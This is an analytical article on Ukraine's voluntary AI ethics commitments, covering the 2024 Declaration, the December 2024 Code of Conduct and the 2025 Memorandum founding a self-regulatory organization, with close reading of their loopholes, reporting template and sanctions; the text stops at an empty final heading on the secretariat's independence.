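# Voluntary AI ethics commitments and self-regulation by Ukrainian technology companies

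## The September 2024 declaration and the policy behind it

Between September 2024 and June 2025, a group of technology companies working in Ukraine signed three documents on the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI). All three are voluntary, and Ukraine had no binding law on AI when the companies signed them. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) started the process and publishes the texts. Its main partner outside government was the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian non-governmental organization with long experience in digital rights.

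- 24 September 2024: nine companies signed the *Declaration on Self-Regulation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (the Declaration), a statement of intent.
- 16 December 2024: this is the date on the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (the Code), which fourteen companies signed.
- 30 June 2025: fourteen companies signed the Memorandum and so founded a self-regulatory organization, in which member companies supervise one another's compliance with the Code.

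Accounts of the process often conflate the Declaration, the Code and the Memorandum. Nine companies signed the Declaration, and fourteen signed the Code not quite three months later. SoftServe, one of the largest Ukrainian software firms, signed the Code but not the Declaration. The Memorandum also has fourteen signatories, but they are not the same fourteen that signed the Code. *Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply and 10 other IT companies have signed*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, lists Bluebird, a maker of military radio electronics, among the signatories of the Code. The Memorandum lists the software developer Yieldy instead.

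### The bottom-up approach

The ministry had settled on voluntary commitments about a year before any company signed one. In October 2023 it presented a roadmap for regulating AI, which its expert committee on AI, made up of businesspeople, scientists and educators, had developed. The announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), calls the plan the bottom-up approach, a name it has kept. Under this approach, companies first receive tools to prepare for future requirements, and the law comes afterwards. In the announcement, deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov described voluntary codes of conduct as one way to form a culture of self-regulation.

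The full argument appeared in June 2024 in Hordii Rumiantsev's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), which the ministry released for three months of public comment. The White Paper describes itself as analytical material, not a public policy document in the legal sense, but it remains the main account of what the ministry wanted from companies and why.

The first of the plan's two stages was to last two to three years, with no new binding rules on AI. During this stage, the ministry would build a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies develop or test products against the coming requirements with help from state experts. Places would be limited, so products with a medium or high impact on human rights would get priority. The ministry planned to identify these products through a risk assessment, a set of questions used to grade a product's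 impact as low, medium or high. On its *Regulation* page, the ministry says it would pilot and adapt HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method. Companies could also label their systems voluntarily, disclosing as much about training data and algorithms as they chose, and could consult general and sectoral guides.

Rumiantsev puts codes of conduct halfway between guides, which anyone may ignore, and law. Companies that sign a code commit to it publicly and are expected to keep that commitment to protect their reputations. To check compliance, the ministry suggested periodic voluntary reports or quarterly meetings of the signatories, but acknowledged that it had no authority to make anyone report.

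The second stage is a Ukrainian law modelled on the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Act bans a small number of uses and places heavy duties, including documentation and human oversight, on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Most other systems have light duties or none. The EU has since agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, as Ekonomichna Pravda reported in *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують*.

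Ukraine has to match the Act because it wants to join the EU, and candidates must bring their law into line with EU law. At a meeting with Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024, according to Rumiantsev, EU representatives ruled out waiting for accession, when the Act would apply directly, as EU regulations do in every member state. They wanted the rules in national law beforehand and a supervisory body already at work on the day of accession. They also refused to accept the Council of Europe's convention on AI as a substitute. However, they set no dates for particular provisions, and the ministry took this as permission to bring the rules in gradually. The White Paper proposed to start drafting the law as soon as the EU had adopted the Act. A government working group on the law held its first meeting in June 2026, according to Minfin's *Україна розробляє закон про штучний інтелект за стандартами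 ЄС* (2026).

### Why the law was to come last

One of the ministry's reasons for waiting was that the state could not yet enforce a law. Rumiantsev argues that harm from AI can repeat quickly, so a ban that people can enforce only in court does little to protect them. Some authority has to be able to order a company to stop at once. Such an authority needs money and specialists, and Rumiantsev thought it "extremely unlikely" that Ukraine would find them in wartime. The White Paper cites the £10 million that the British government intended to spend just on preparing its existing regulators for AI. If Ukraine passed a law too early, the state could not track every offending company, so it could not fine them all or ban every product that broke the rules.

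AI was also new, complex and still changing, which made it hard to write a law that would last. The White Paper calls this the "first and most important risk". Legislators writing rules for online commerce could draw on a long history of rules for ordinary commerce, but present-day AI had no offline predecessor. Rumiantsev thought it misguided for Ukraine to be among the first to legislate, and his rule of thumb was to "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own."

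The White Paper cites both the market and EU accession as reasons for the eventual law to copy the EU's. In a survey of AI companies working in Ukraine, 94 had their headquarters in the country and 125 abroad. Firms that sell to EU customers, or build components for EU partners, will have to meet the Act's requirements regardless of Ukrainian law. On this view, Britain and Japan can write their own rules because they have large domestic markets and are not preparing to join the EU.

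Weak enforcement is a good argument against passing a law in 2024, but it also weakens the case for voluntary codes. If a legal ban without a regulator protects nobody in time, a promise backed by neither a law nor a regulator should protect people less. Rumiantsev comes close to conceding this, writing that "we do not currently have a better tool" than guides and similar soft law, and insisting that they are no alternative to binding rules. The White Paper expects citizens to benefit mostly indirectly, through a market that becomes safer as companies build more products to the future standard. Existing law, above all on personal data, still applies in the meantime. The plan excludes the defence sector entirely because Russia would not accept the same limits.

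The ministry had no clear direction from public opinion. The White Paper cites a Kantar survey in which 45% of respondents thought Ukraine needed a law on AI, 14% were against and 41% were undecided.

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the White Paper through a project on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and, together with UK Dev, the British government's development programme, through a second project on digital transformation. It carries the standard disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect those of USAID or the American government. The ministry needed aid money for a policy paper, which is consistent with what it wrote about the cost of a regulator.

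### Who started the process

In the White Paper, the ministry said it did not want to shape a culture of self-regulation from the top down and would draft a code if the industry requested one. It ended up taking a larger role. The Memorandum lists the ministry as an initiator of the Code, along with CEDEM and the ministry's expert committee on AI. DroneUA (2024), a drone and robotics group that signed both the Declaration and the Code, names the same three initiators in its own announcement. Companies joined voluntarily, at the invitation of the state and CEDEM, which was already working with the state.

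CEDEM was part of the ministry's plans before the Declaration existed. Rumiantsev proposed agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google under which Ukrainian civil society organizations would filter users' complaints about AI and pass the serious ones to the platforms for priority review. CEDEM was one of two organizations that had agreed to do this. The White Paper estimates that four such agreements could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations, but that figure is the four companies' share of the market for generative AI models and platforms. Market share is a poor guide to where violations happen, because a small firm's hiring tool may do more damage than a popular chatbot. Still, the proposal shows that the ministry planned a separate route for the largest providers, and none of the four signed the Declaration.

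### The nine signatories

The companies take some work to identify because the Declaration's signature block gives people's names and job titles but not their employers. The English version also lists Dmitriy Sofyna twice by mistake, in third place as "CEO & Co-founder" and in fifth as chief executive of an R&D centre. In the Ukrainian original, *Декларація про саморегулювання у сфері штучного інтелекту в Україні*, the third signatory is Andrii Kusyi, so nine people signed, not the eight named in the English text. The ministry's Telegram announcement, as reported in UNN's *9 Ukrainian IT companies sign a declaration*, confirms that there were nine companies but does not name them.

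DroneUA has stated that it was one of the nine. The other eight are a fairly safe inference, because the first nine companies in the Memorandum's list of founders match, in order, the nine people who signed the Declaration. For example, a specialist in computational linguistics matches Grammarly, and the head of an R&D centre matches WINSTARS.AI, which the Memorandum describes as an R&D centre.

| Signatory | Company | What the company does |
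|---|---|---|
| Mariana Romanyshyn | Grammarly | AI assistant for writing in English |
| Volodymyr Kubytskyi | MacPaw | Software for macOS and iOS |
| Andrii Kusyi | LetsData | Detection of hostile information campaigns in the media |
| Serhiy Malenkyi | DroneUA | Drones, robotics and backup energy systems |
| Dmitriy Sofyna | WINSTARS.AI | Custom AI systems for businesses |
| Bogdana Sydorenko | Gametree.me | App for finding people to play games with |
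| Oleksii Orap | YouScan.io | Social media analytics |
| Oleksii Skrypka | EVE.calls | Voice technology and conversational AI |
| Dmytro Kozlovskyy | Valtech | International digital services |

On this reading, LUN, Bluebird, SoftServe, Uklon and Preply joined only with the Code. The nine companies' products carry quite different risks. An app that matches gamers raises few of the questions that a media-monitoring system does. The Declaration allows for this in general terms by referring to the companies' different roles in the life cycle of an AI system, but it sets no stricter commitments for riskier products.

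### What they declared

The Declaration is a couple of pages long. The companies first accept that AI systems can harm society and citizens. They then state their aim of properly balancing citizens' rights and protection from risk against the interests of the industry and innovation. From this balance they derive a request on behalf of industry, that regulation should "adequately consider the interests of domestic businesses". In the next paragraph, they cite citizens' rights as the reason to act early and as an argument for self-regulation and co-regulation. The document is thus partly a commitment and partly a position on future law, which is understandable because the companies had just read the ministry's plan for such a law.

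The Declaration then lists eight principles: a risk-based approach; safety and reliability; privacy and the protection of personal data; fairness and justice; transparency and explainability; human oversight and monitoring; leadership and awareness-raising; and respect for intellectual property law. Each gets a single line, and the companies left the details of what each requires for the Code.

Just before listing the eight principles, the signatories "declare our intent to make appropriate efforts" towards them. A company that signed therefore announced that it intended to try to make its "relevant" systems explainable, but did not commit to doing so. The declaration does not specify which efforts are appropriate or which systems are relevant. The Ukrainian phrase, *належних зусиль*, could also be translated as "due efforts", which sounds slightly firmer but sets no standard either. Some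 of the principles are weaker than others. On human oversight, the companies intend only to promote the introduction of mechanisms, and on intellectual property, they intend to make efforts to comply with laws that already bind them. The signatories may also revise the list at any time.

The ministry described all this more boldly. In a statement carried by UNN, it said that by signing, the companies had shown that they "will use artificial intelligence in their products while respecting human rights". It added that the standards they were about to write would make them more competitive and help them attract investment. The Declaration supports a weaker claim. It has no reporting duty, complaints procedure or penalty, so an outsider would have had great difficulty showing that a signatory had broken it. This may not matter much for a document meant to get companies to draft standards together,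 but the signatures alone are no evidence of how any of the nine built or used AI.

One commitment has a deadline. The companies expressed their intention to help form an initiative group, each delegating a responsible person with enough time for the work, and to complete a code of conduct within three months of signing. Like the others, this commitment is worded as an aim, but anyone can check the result. The three months ended on 24 December 2024. The Code is dated 16 December, eight days before the deadline, and five more companies had joined by then.

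## The December 2024 code of conduct

Five companies joined the original nine for the Code: SoftServe, Preply, Uklon, LUN and BlueBird. SoftServe writes software and advises businesses on technology, Preply connects learners with tutors online, Uklon runs a ride-hailing app, and LUN builds sites for finding homes to rent or buy. BlueBird's inclusion is unusual because it makes military radio electronics, and the Code does not apply to defence.

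### BlueBird and Yieldy

The Memorandum's list of founders has the same names as dev.ua's list of the Code's signatories, except that Yieldy appears in BlueBird's place, between LUN and SoftServe. A reader could easily conclude that BlueBird had changed its name.

The evidence suggests otherwise. The Memorandum describes Yieldy as a Ukrainian company that develops software and brings AI into business processes. *Contact Yieldy*, its profile in Clutch's directory of service providers, lists a founding year of 2023, a Los Angeles location, and services including web development, advertising and AI integration. *Yieldy*, its page on the Ukrainian job site Work.ua, advertises account-management software and an AI assistant for documents. Neither profile mentions defence work or a former name.

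BlueBird appears to be the defence manufacturer BlueBird Tech, which announced under its own name, in *Our company will develop Ukrainian guided bombs*, that it would begin serial production of the bombs. Only dev.ua's description connects the signatory with this manufacturer, but web development and bomb manufacturing are very different businesses. Yieldy is almost certainly a separate firm.

It is less clear whether Yieldy ever signed the Code. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ethics and responsibility* reported in July 2025 that all fourteen founders had signed both documents. But a copy of the Ukrainian text on the ministry's site, which adds three signatories (Artellence, Vodafone Ukraine and Berta), still lists BlueBird and omits Yieldy. Whether Yieldy signed makes little practical difference, since the Memorandum obliges every member to follow the Code.

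### Eight duties and fifty examples

For each principle, the Code sets out a duty and lists measures that compliance "may include". Sixteen of the fifty measures concern personal data. The duties are firmer than anything in the Declaration, but no single measure is compulsory, and the wording often lets the company judge what is appropriate. The table covers five of the principles; fairness, transparency and human oversight need more explanation.

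| Principle | What companies must do | Examples of measures | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Accept responsibility for their AI systems and manage risks "when necessary" | Assess effects on human rights; write crisis protocols | Whether measures are necessary, and which ones |
| Safety and robustness | Take appropriate measures to keep users safe and systems reliable | Record and fix security incidents; test systems before release | How to test, and how much cybersecurity is enough |
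| Privacy and data protection | Handle personal data as the law requires | Collect only the data they need; document the legal basis for using them | Which safeguards to use |
| Awareness building and leadership | Support new standards and inform users about ethical AI | Fund research; help to run public courses | Almost everything |
| Intellectual property | Obey intellectual property law | Consult rights holders about possible infringements; set up a system for handling notices | Which procedures to add to the legal minimum |

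The English version uses "should" for the duty to build awareness and "must" for most of the other duties. The Ukrainian text uses *повинні* ("must") for both, so the softer tone comes from the translation. However, the duty to build awareness applies only at each company's discretion and according to its capabilities.

**Fairness.** Companies must design AI systems to avoid human rights violations, discrimination and bias at every stage of the life cycle. They must also ensure that their training data are representative, which, according to the examples, means reflecting the population's gender, age, social status and place of residence. The Code applies this duty equally to companies that train their own models and those that build products on another firm's model. It is demanding for the former and close to impossible for the latter, because they usually cannot inspect or change the training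 data.

Compliance with the Code may include refraining from "widely prohibited practices", namely social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics), manipulating people's behaviour and real-time facial recognition. This is only one example of a possible measure, whereas the EU AI Act prohibits social scoring, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ethical implementation of AI* notes.

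The English version also makes an exception where applicable law explicitly permits these practices. The Ukrainian exception is a little wider and covers any case where the law provides otherwise. Applicable law means Ukrainian law and treaties Ukraine has ratified, so the EU Act does not count. A company that ran a social scoring system would probably still breach the general duty to avoid discrimination, but a critic would have to argue this without a flat prohibition to cite.

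**Transparency.** Companies must be open about how their systems work and reach decisions, give clear information about what they can and cannot do, and disclose the sources of their training data. The examples are less demanding than the duty, with only generalized descriptions of the types of training data, without confidential details, and public access to the datasets "where possible". Describing the type of data doesn't necessarily disclose its source. A company could truthfully state that it had trained a model on customer messages without saying whose messages they were or how it had obtained them.

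Another example in the Code is labelling "where appropriate", such as a notice that the user is dealing with an AI system and not a person, or a warning that the results may contain errors. *Ukrainian IT leaders set standards for the use of AI* (Karpliuk, 2024) reported the ministry's summary of the Code, which lists labelling AI-generated content among the companies' principles. The Code has no such measure, since it suggests a notice on a chatbot but no label for an article or picture that the chatbot produces. The summary also presents labelling and feedback channels for users as settled principles, although both are optional examples in the Code.

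**Human oversight.** Companies must ensure that a person can review and correct an AI system's decisions, and must give users the right to challenge them. This applies to decisions with legal or other significant consequences for the user, or a substantial impact on public interests such as democracy, public safety or health. It would cover a refused loan, for example, but not a poor film recommendation.

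The Code's examples include a complaints portal connected to the person who oversees the system, a channel for employees to report unethical use, and ethical commitments in job descriptions. The Code does not set a deadline for answering a challenge or require the reviewer to be independent of the team that built the system. It also calls for companies to review their systems at intervals they choose.

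The Code gives only users the right to challenge a decision, and it defines a user as an individual who interacts with the service. This excludes some people affected by AI. LetsData, for example, told Ukrainska Pravda that it detects fake accounts. If its software mistakenly flagged a genuine account, the owner would not be a user of LetsData and so would have no right under the Code to challenge the result.

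### What the law already required

The duties on personal data and intellectual property are largely promises to obey existing law. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Ukraine* identifies a 2010 law as the country's main act on personal data. According to the Ukrainian Ombudsman, that law gives people the right to know the sources of their data and why it is processed, to access it, and to demand that false or unlawfully processed data be corrected or destroyed. People may also learn how automatic processing of their data works, and the law protects them from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. The Code's privacy examples repeat most of these rights, which companies must respect whether or not they sign.

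The Code does add some privacy measures that are not among the rights on the Ombudsman's list, including impact assessments, privacy by design, and regular staff training. Its right to challenge a decision is also broader than the protection in the 2010 law because it covers significant non-legal consequences. For example, a passenger barred by a taxi app's automated fraud check might struggle to show a legal consequence but could still invoke the Code.

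The additions on intellectual property are mostly procedures for dealing with rights holders. The companies also commit to a "fair distribution of benefits" from AI. This goes beyond obeying the law, but the Code does not define the phrase. The companies are also to determine who owns AI-generated content, although Rumiantsev had left that question to intellectual property legislation.

Most of what the Code adds therefore concerns risk assessment, testing, bias, notices to users and human review. The ministry gave developers separate guidance on some of these subjects in its June 2025 recommendations, which have chapters on human oversight, copyright and preventing discrimination.

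### Defence, confidentiality and risk

The Code does not cover the development or use of AI in national security and defence. This follows the White Paper, where Rumiantsev argued that only international humanitarian law, backed by a working oversight mechanism, could effectively govern military AI. The EU AI Act has a comparable exemption, as Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) point out in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*.

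Because Ukraine is at war, the exclusion removes a good deal of AI work from the Code. BlueBird signed the Code, but it covers little or none of the company's main business. DroneUA is a harder case. On its website, the company describes itself as an importer and integrator of drones and robotics for agriculture, energy and surveying, and says its technology is in use on more than 4 million hectares of Ukrainian farmland. The Code covers AI that guides a sprayer over a field, but the exclusion would apply if a military unit used the same software for reconnaissance.

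The Code has no rule for products with both civilian and military uses. It also doesn't name anyone to decide whether to treat them as civilian or military, so in practice the company decides. LetsData could also argue that detecting hostile information campaigns is national security work.

The wartime argument explains why Ukraine does not want to restrict its own weapons. It is a weaker reason to leave out testing, incident records and protection against hacking, which an army also wants from its suppliers. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has proposed voluntary guidelines for companies working on military AI in its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. The framework treats design, data practices and testing as factors that affect a military system's reliability. Ukrainian defence companies could adopt similar guidelines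 without waiting for a treaty.

Every signatory also implements the principles only within the limits permissible for it, taking into account non-disclosure agreements, trade secrets, other contracts and its own internal policies. The allowance for contracts is reasonable, because SoftServe and Valtech build systems for clients, who may forbid them to disclose anything about the data or the product. The allowance for internal policies is harder to defend, because a company writes those itself and could use one to excuse itself from a duty. The Code's final provisions do commit the companies to revise their AI policies to match the Code, but again only within the limits permissible for each company.

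The Code also requires companies to implement each principle to a degree that fits the system's characteristics and level of risk, as defined by the classification framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This is sensible because the signatories' products differ so much. But the Code does not list risk levels or match them to particular measures, and the OECD framework mainly describes AI systems by features such as their context, data and output. The OECD's own entry on the Code refers only to its "risk-based approach". Companies therefore have to work out their own scale. The ministry's planned risk assessment could provide one, but the Code does not mention that assessment.

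### One example is enough

The signatories had six months to prepare before the first reporting period. They also promised to support the creation of a self-regulatory organization in that time. Counting from the date on the Code, the deadline was 16 June 2025, and the Memorandum came two weeks late.

The Code requires very little of companies for the reporting period. A company complies if it implements "at least one example of the principles" and describes how in its report. This probably means that one of the fifty measures is enough.

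A hypothetical taxi app uses AI to answer customers' questions, set fares and suspend drivers it suspects of fraud. On the natural reading of the Code, the company complies for the year if it adds a notice to its chatbot telling customers that they are talking to a machine, and reports that it has done so.

The notice is useful, but it covers the least serious of the three uses. The company may never have checked whether its fares discriminate. Oleksii Skrypka, the founder of EVE.calls, gave Ukrainska Pravda this example of hidden harm, in which an algorithm raises taxi prices in certain districts or for customers whose profiles suggest they can pay more. A driver whom the system suspends by mistake may have no human to appeal to. The company also may not have tested its fraud detection or disclosed where its training data came from. The problem would be larger at a real company with many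 systems. Uklon's chief technical officer told Ukrainska Pravda that its services use 16 applications of language models and other machine learning, though nothing suggests that Uklon plans to report on only one.

One of the fifty measures is to appoint a person responsible for data protection "where required by law". A company could choose this measure, make the appointment during the reporting period and describe it in its report without doing anything beyond its legal duty.

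On a stricter reading, a company has to implement at least one example from each principle, eight in all. The Code gives this reading some support, since each principle has its own duty, the same paragraph mentions "full compliance", and the final provisions commit companies to all the principles. The Ukrainian wording, *мінімум 1 прикладу з принципів* ("at least 1 example from the principles"), allows this reading but fits the lenient one better, because drafters who wanted eight measures could easily have written "from each principle".

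Under either reading, a company can comply on paper without doing what the Code says it "must" do. Even with eight measures, the taxi company could satisfy the principle of human oversight by updating its job descriptions and still leave the suspended driver without an appeal.

The paragraph appears under a heading about the initial implementation phase, so the drafters may have meant the low standard to be temporary. Modest initial requirements would make sense for small firms with no compliance staff. But the Code does not specify when the phase ends or what standard will follow.

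The companies also promised to share reports with one another at least once a year. Each report should describe the measures taken, any problems in complying and the company's plans. The taxi company would therefore have to write more than a line about its chatbot, and an honest account of its problems might mention the fares and the drivers. However, the Code requires it to share the report only with the other signatories. The reputational pressure that Rumiantsev was counting on works best when customers and journalists can see which companies have kept their commitments.

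The companies promised to publish annual materials about their work on the Code, "e.g., AI-related blogs or similar content". The Code sets no minimum content for these materials, so a company could publish a general post about responsible AI each year without revealing which measure it had counted as its one example.

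## The self-regulatory organization and its annual reports

The Code relied on its signatories to read one another's reports. The Memorandum, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025) publishes on its site, assigns this task to a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The fourteen founders became members automatically. They govern the SRO through a general meeting, while a secretariat handles the daily work. The secretariat consists of representatives of CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association, a trade association of Ukrainian technology companies.

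### Signatories and members

A signatory, which has accepted only the Code, must report every year and can face sanctions but has no say in running the SRO. A member has also signed the Memorandum and may vote. Four signatories of the Code (BlueBird, Artellence, Vodafone Ukraine and Berta) are not among the SRO's founders.

The Code requires these four to report once a year, but the deadline and the sanctions appear only in the Memorandum, which does not list them as parties. If Berta filed late, it could argue that it had never agreed to a deadline. Any signatory may propose a change to the Code, but only members vote on it, so the four could also be bound by amendments they had opposed.

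To become a signatory, a company applies to the secretariat and explains how it plans to implement the Code. It must also meet at least one of four criteria: documentation of its own AI product, an in-house team of AI specialists, real uses of its own AI, or public activity in the field. Taking part in hackathons could satisfy the last criterion. All four concern whether the company works with AI rather than how responsibly it does so. The application form includes a question about whether the company has an internal policy on ethical AI, but the company does not need one to meet the criteria.

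Two clauses of the Memorandum conflict on who admits new signatories. Under clause 5.2, the members vote on each one by electronic ballot. Under clause 7.4, the secretariat checks the application and makes the decision within 30 calendar days. The time limits would allow the secretariat to screen applications before a vote, since a ballot needs ten working days' notice, but clause 7.4 gives the secretariat the decision itself. An applicant that competes with a member would much prefer clause 7.4, because under clause 5.2 its rivals can turn it down.

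Joining the SRO requires a separate application, a letter of recommendation from a member and a vote of the members. The letter gives some assurance that somebody in the industry knows the applicant, but a company with no contacts among the members cannot apply, however good its practices are. The Memorandum does not specify what the recommending member should vouch for.

Members must give six months' notice to leave, so a company could not quickly resign to avoid filing an awkward annual report. If it gave notice in September, for example, it would still be a member when reports are due on 31 January. However, the heaviest penalty for not reporting is exclusion, which would do little to deter a company that is already leaving. The Memorandum does not specify how a signatory outside the SRO can withdraw from the Code, or whether a member that leaves the SRO remains a signatory.

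### Votes and money

The general meeting takes place at least once a year, in person or by video. Members can also vote by email or online form over a set period. Each company has one vote, so Gametree.me's vote counts as much as SoftServe's.

More than half of the members must take part in a decision, which means at least eight of the fourteen. Most decisions, including amending the Memorandum or dissolving the SRO, need a simple majority of those taking part, so five companies could pass them at a meeting of eight. Changing the Code is harder because it takes a majority of the members' votes, which most naturally means eight.

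The Memorandum requires 51% of the votes cast to admit or exclude a company. With fourteen members, this is the same as a simple majority. The two rules first give different results when 51 companies vote, because 26 votes is a majority but slightly less than 51%.

The Memorandum does not provide for membership fees. The organization expects to be funded mainly by grants from international organizations, foundations and programmes, and by joint projects with other organizations and companies. The secretariat looks for donors and accounts for the spending, and the general meeting checks that the money is spent as intended. Part of any grant may fund the secretariat.

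This means the secretariat does not depend on dues from the companies whose reports it reads. But the Memorandum also mentions sponsors and partners, and it does not bar members from being either. The larger difficulty is that reading reports and carrying out audits is regular work, while grants are usually temporary. The Memorandum makes no provision for grants running out.

### Standing in Ukrainian law

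The SRO is almost certainly not a legal entity. The Memorandum took effect when the companies signed it, and it has no clause on registration, a charter, a registered address or legal personality. Ukrainian legal writing generally uses the term "self-regulatory organization" for something more formal. Filatova (2013), in an article on the concept and features of these organizations, classifies them as non-entrepreneurial societies, a type of legal entity. The AI organization looks like a contract among fourteen companies. Without legal personality it cannot own money or employ anyone, so CEDEM or the IT Ukraine Association would presumably have to receive any grant on its behalf.

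Ukrainian law gives some self-regulatory organizations an official status. In its 2017 green paper *Self-regulation in Ukraine*, the Better Regulation Delivery Office (BRDO), a Ukrainian policy office, found 39 separate legal acts on self-regulation but no general law. These acts allowed official status in fifteen fields, including land valuation, insurance and tourism, but not information technology. Twenty organizations had the status, all in five of the fifteen fields. In four others, including tourism, no organization could obtain it because the government had never issued the procedure.

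The green paper also recognized that companies could regulate themselves without official status, and cited bodies in advertising, medicine and education that already did. So the AI organization can lawfully call itself self-regulatory in the ordinary sense. BRDO also invited discussion of whether self-regulation could be based on a contract.

Attempts to pass a general law go back at least to 2011, when a parliamentary committee recommended a bill, according to the Verkhovna Rada's *The Committee on Industrial and Regulatory Policy and Entrepreneurship recommends the Parliament* (2011). BRDO drafted a newer bill, number 4221, which aims to open official status to every kind of business. Parliament registered it in 2020, and BRDO describes it as a draft on its page about the reform. BRDO's count is nine years old and the list of fields may have changed, but the Memorandum doesn't refer to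 any law that would give the SRO official status.

In some fields, such as insurance and architecture, the state can delegate powers to a recognized organization. The AI organization has no such powers. It cannot order a company to withdraw a product, and a company it excludes can keep selling everything it sold before. The government evidently does not see it as the future regulator either. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft national AI strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, calls for the state to designate an independent body to supervise the market and to provide that body with money and experts.

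### One report from start to finish

If the hypothetical taxi company joins the SRO, it fills in the official template and submits its report on 2026 by 31 January 2027. According to dev.ua's *14 leading Ukrainian IT companies signed a memorandum*, the companies developed the template with the ministry, CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association.

The company first names the person responsible for ethical AI and describes how it develops or uses AI. It then defines the report's scope, either by listing the departments that work with AI and fall under the Memorandum or by stating that the whole company does. The Memorandum has no exemption for departments. A ride-hailing company that listed only customer support would leave out any AI used for fares and drivers, and the secretariat would need to know the business well to notice.

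The main part of the template covers the Code's eight principles. For each one, the company selects whether it applies and, if it does, lists the internal documents that govern it and the date it last reviewed each document. Under the human oversight principle, the taxi company might enter "Driver Suspension Policy, March 2026". The template has no field for what the policy contains, whether staff follow it or how many drivers have used it to get their accounts back.

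Five principles should apply to everyone. The other three have exceptions:

- Privacy may not apply to a company that handles no personal data, including anonymized data.
- Human oversight may not apply if the AI's decisions have no significant consequences for users or for the public interests listed in the Code.
- Fairness may not apply to a company that does not develop AI, does not use it to make decisions about people, or does not use it in ways that risk discrimination.

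The template does not make clear whether a company must meet all three conditions for the fairness exception or just one. If one is enough, an employer that bought a program to reject job applicants could claim the exception because it had not developed the program. The secretariat may check a claim that a principle does not apply, but the form has no space for the company to give its reasons.

A note at the end of the template weakens the structure further by limiting reports to the principles that companies implemented or worked on during the year. This fits the Code's rule that one example is enough. It also means that the taxi company can leave out human oversight if it did no work on it that year, although the principle plainly applies to suspending drivers.

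The company ends the report with its plans for the following year and a signature. It may add confirmation from an independent third party, and the SRO can then ask how the third party checked the information. The template sets no qualifications for the third party, and leaving this section blank does not count against the company.

The secretariat then analyses the report. It can ask for more information, assess whether the company meets the Code and recommend improvements. The Memorandum sets no deadline for this and no scale for rating reports. It allows audits, which could reveal whether the suspension policy works, but does not require them.

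The three texts do not ask for the same report:

| Subject | Code | Memorandum | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Description of measures and tools | Measures taken and their results | Titles of documents and dates of last review |
| Internal controls | No specific request | Description of controls introduced | No separate field |
| Problems in complying | Yes | No specific request | No field |
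| Violations | No specific request | Any the company found | No field |
| Plans | Yes | No specific request | Yes |
| Outside checks | None | Audits possible | Optional third-party confirmation |

The most serious gap is in the first row. Even the Code's easiest test, the one-example rule, requires a company to describe its measure in the report, but the official template has no field for this. A taxi company that added a notice to its chatbot could fill in every box without mentioning the notice and so, strictly, fail the test.

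The reports have no fields for problems or violations. Other companies could learn from a problem, such as not finding enough data to test fraud detection on drivers from small towns. A supervisor most needs to know about violations, such as suspending drivers without letting them appeal. A company can add either to its report voluntarily, but admitting a violation gives the secretariat grounds for a warning. If every company had to complete these fields, even with "none", it would at least have to make a statement that someone could check.

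Accounts also differ on whether the reports must be public. The IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025) cites the Memorandum for the claim that each company "must publicly report" at least once a year. The Memorandum requires companies to submit reports but has no clause on publishing them. The association may have had in mind the blog posts and other public materials that the Code requires alongside the reports, or it may have expected the secretariat to publish the reports itself. Either way, none of the three texts gives a customer the right to see the taxi company's report.

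### One suspected breach

The Memorandum has no procedure for complaints from the public. If a company wrongly suspends a driver and offers no way to challenge the decision, the driver would have to persuade the secretariat or a member company to take up the case.

If the secretariat suspects a breach, a commission of members examines it, and the company may offer explanations and evidence. The Memorandum does not set the commission's size or bar the company's competitors from serving on it. The company's best defence might be to cite the one-example rule and point to its chatbot notice.

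If the commission rejects that argument, the secretariat can issue an official warning and set a deadline for the company to fix the problem. It can also demand additional reports and corrective action, in this case probably an appeals process for drivers. Another sanction is a temporary restriction of membership rights, which might mean losing the vote. The Memorandum does not state who imposes this restriction or how long it lasts, and it could not affect a signatory outside the SRO, because that signatory has no membership rights.

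The secretariat asks the general meeting to exclude a company that misses the deadline set in a warning, ignores a demand for corrective action or breaches the Code at least twice. Any member can also request exclusion, giving reasons. A single breach is formally enough for a member's request, although the company has 20 calendar days to explain itself and must get a chance to fix whatever it can. A company could therefore face exclusion for a first breach if a rival member raised it, but only a warning if the secretariat did.

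At a meeting of eight, five votes are enough to exclude the company. No rule prevents the accused company from voting, so if it attends, five of the other seven have to vote against it. Those five must also sign the minutes, which makes them answerable for the decision but may discourage a company from voting to exclude a client or business partner.

The company then has 15 calendar days to appeal after receiving notice of the decision. The same members hear the appeal, but it now needs the support of 51% of all members, not just of those voting, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. With fourteen members, the company needs eight votes. If it lost by five votes to three at a meeting of eight, and nobody changed sides, it would have to win over five of the six members who stayed away. Five votes can therefore exclude a member, but it takes eight to reinstate it, which is strange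 for an organization whose sanctions depend on reputation.

Exclusion removes the company from the public list of signatories. The Memorandum sets no fine and does not require the SRO to announce its reasons. The driver would still be suspended, and the company could describe its departure as a business decision.

### How independent is the secretariat?

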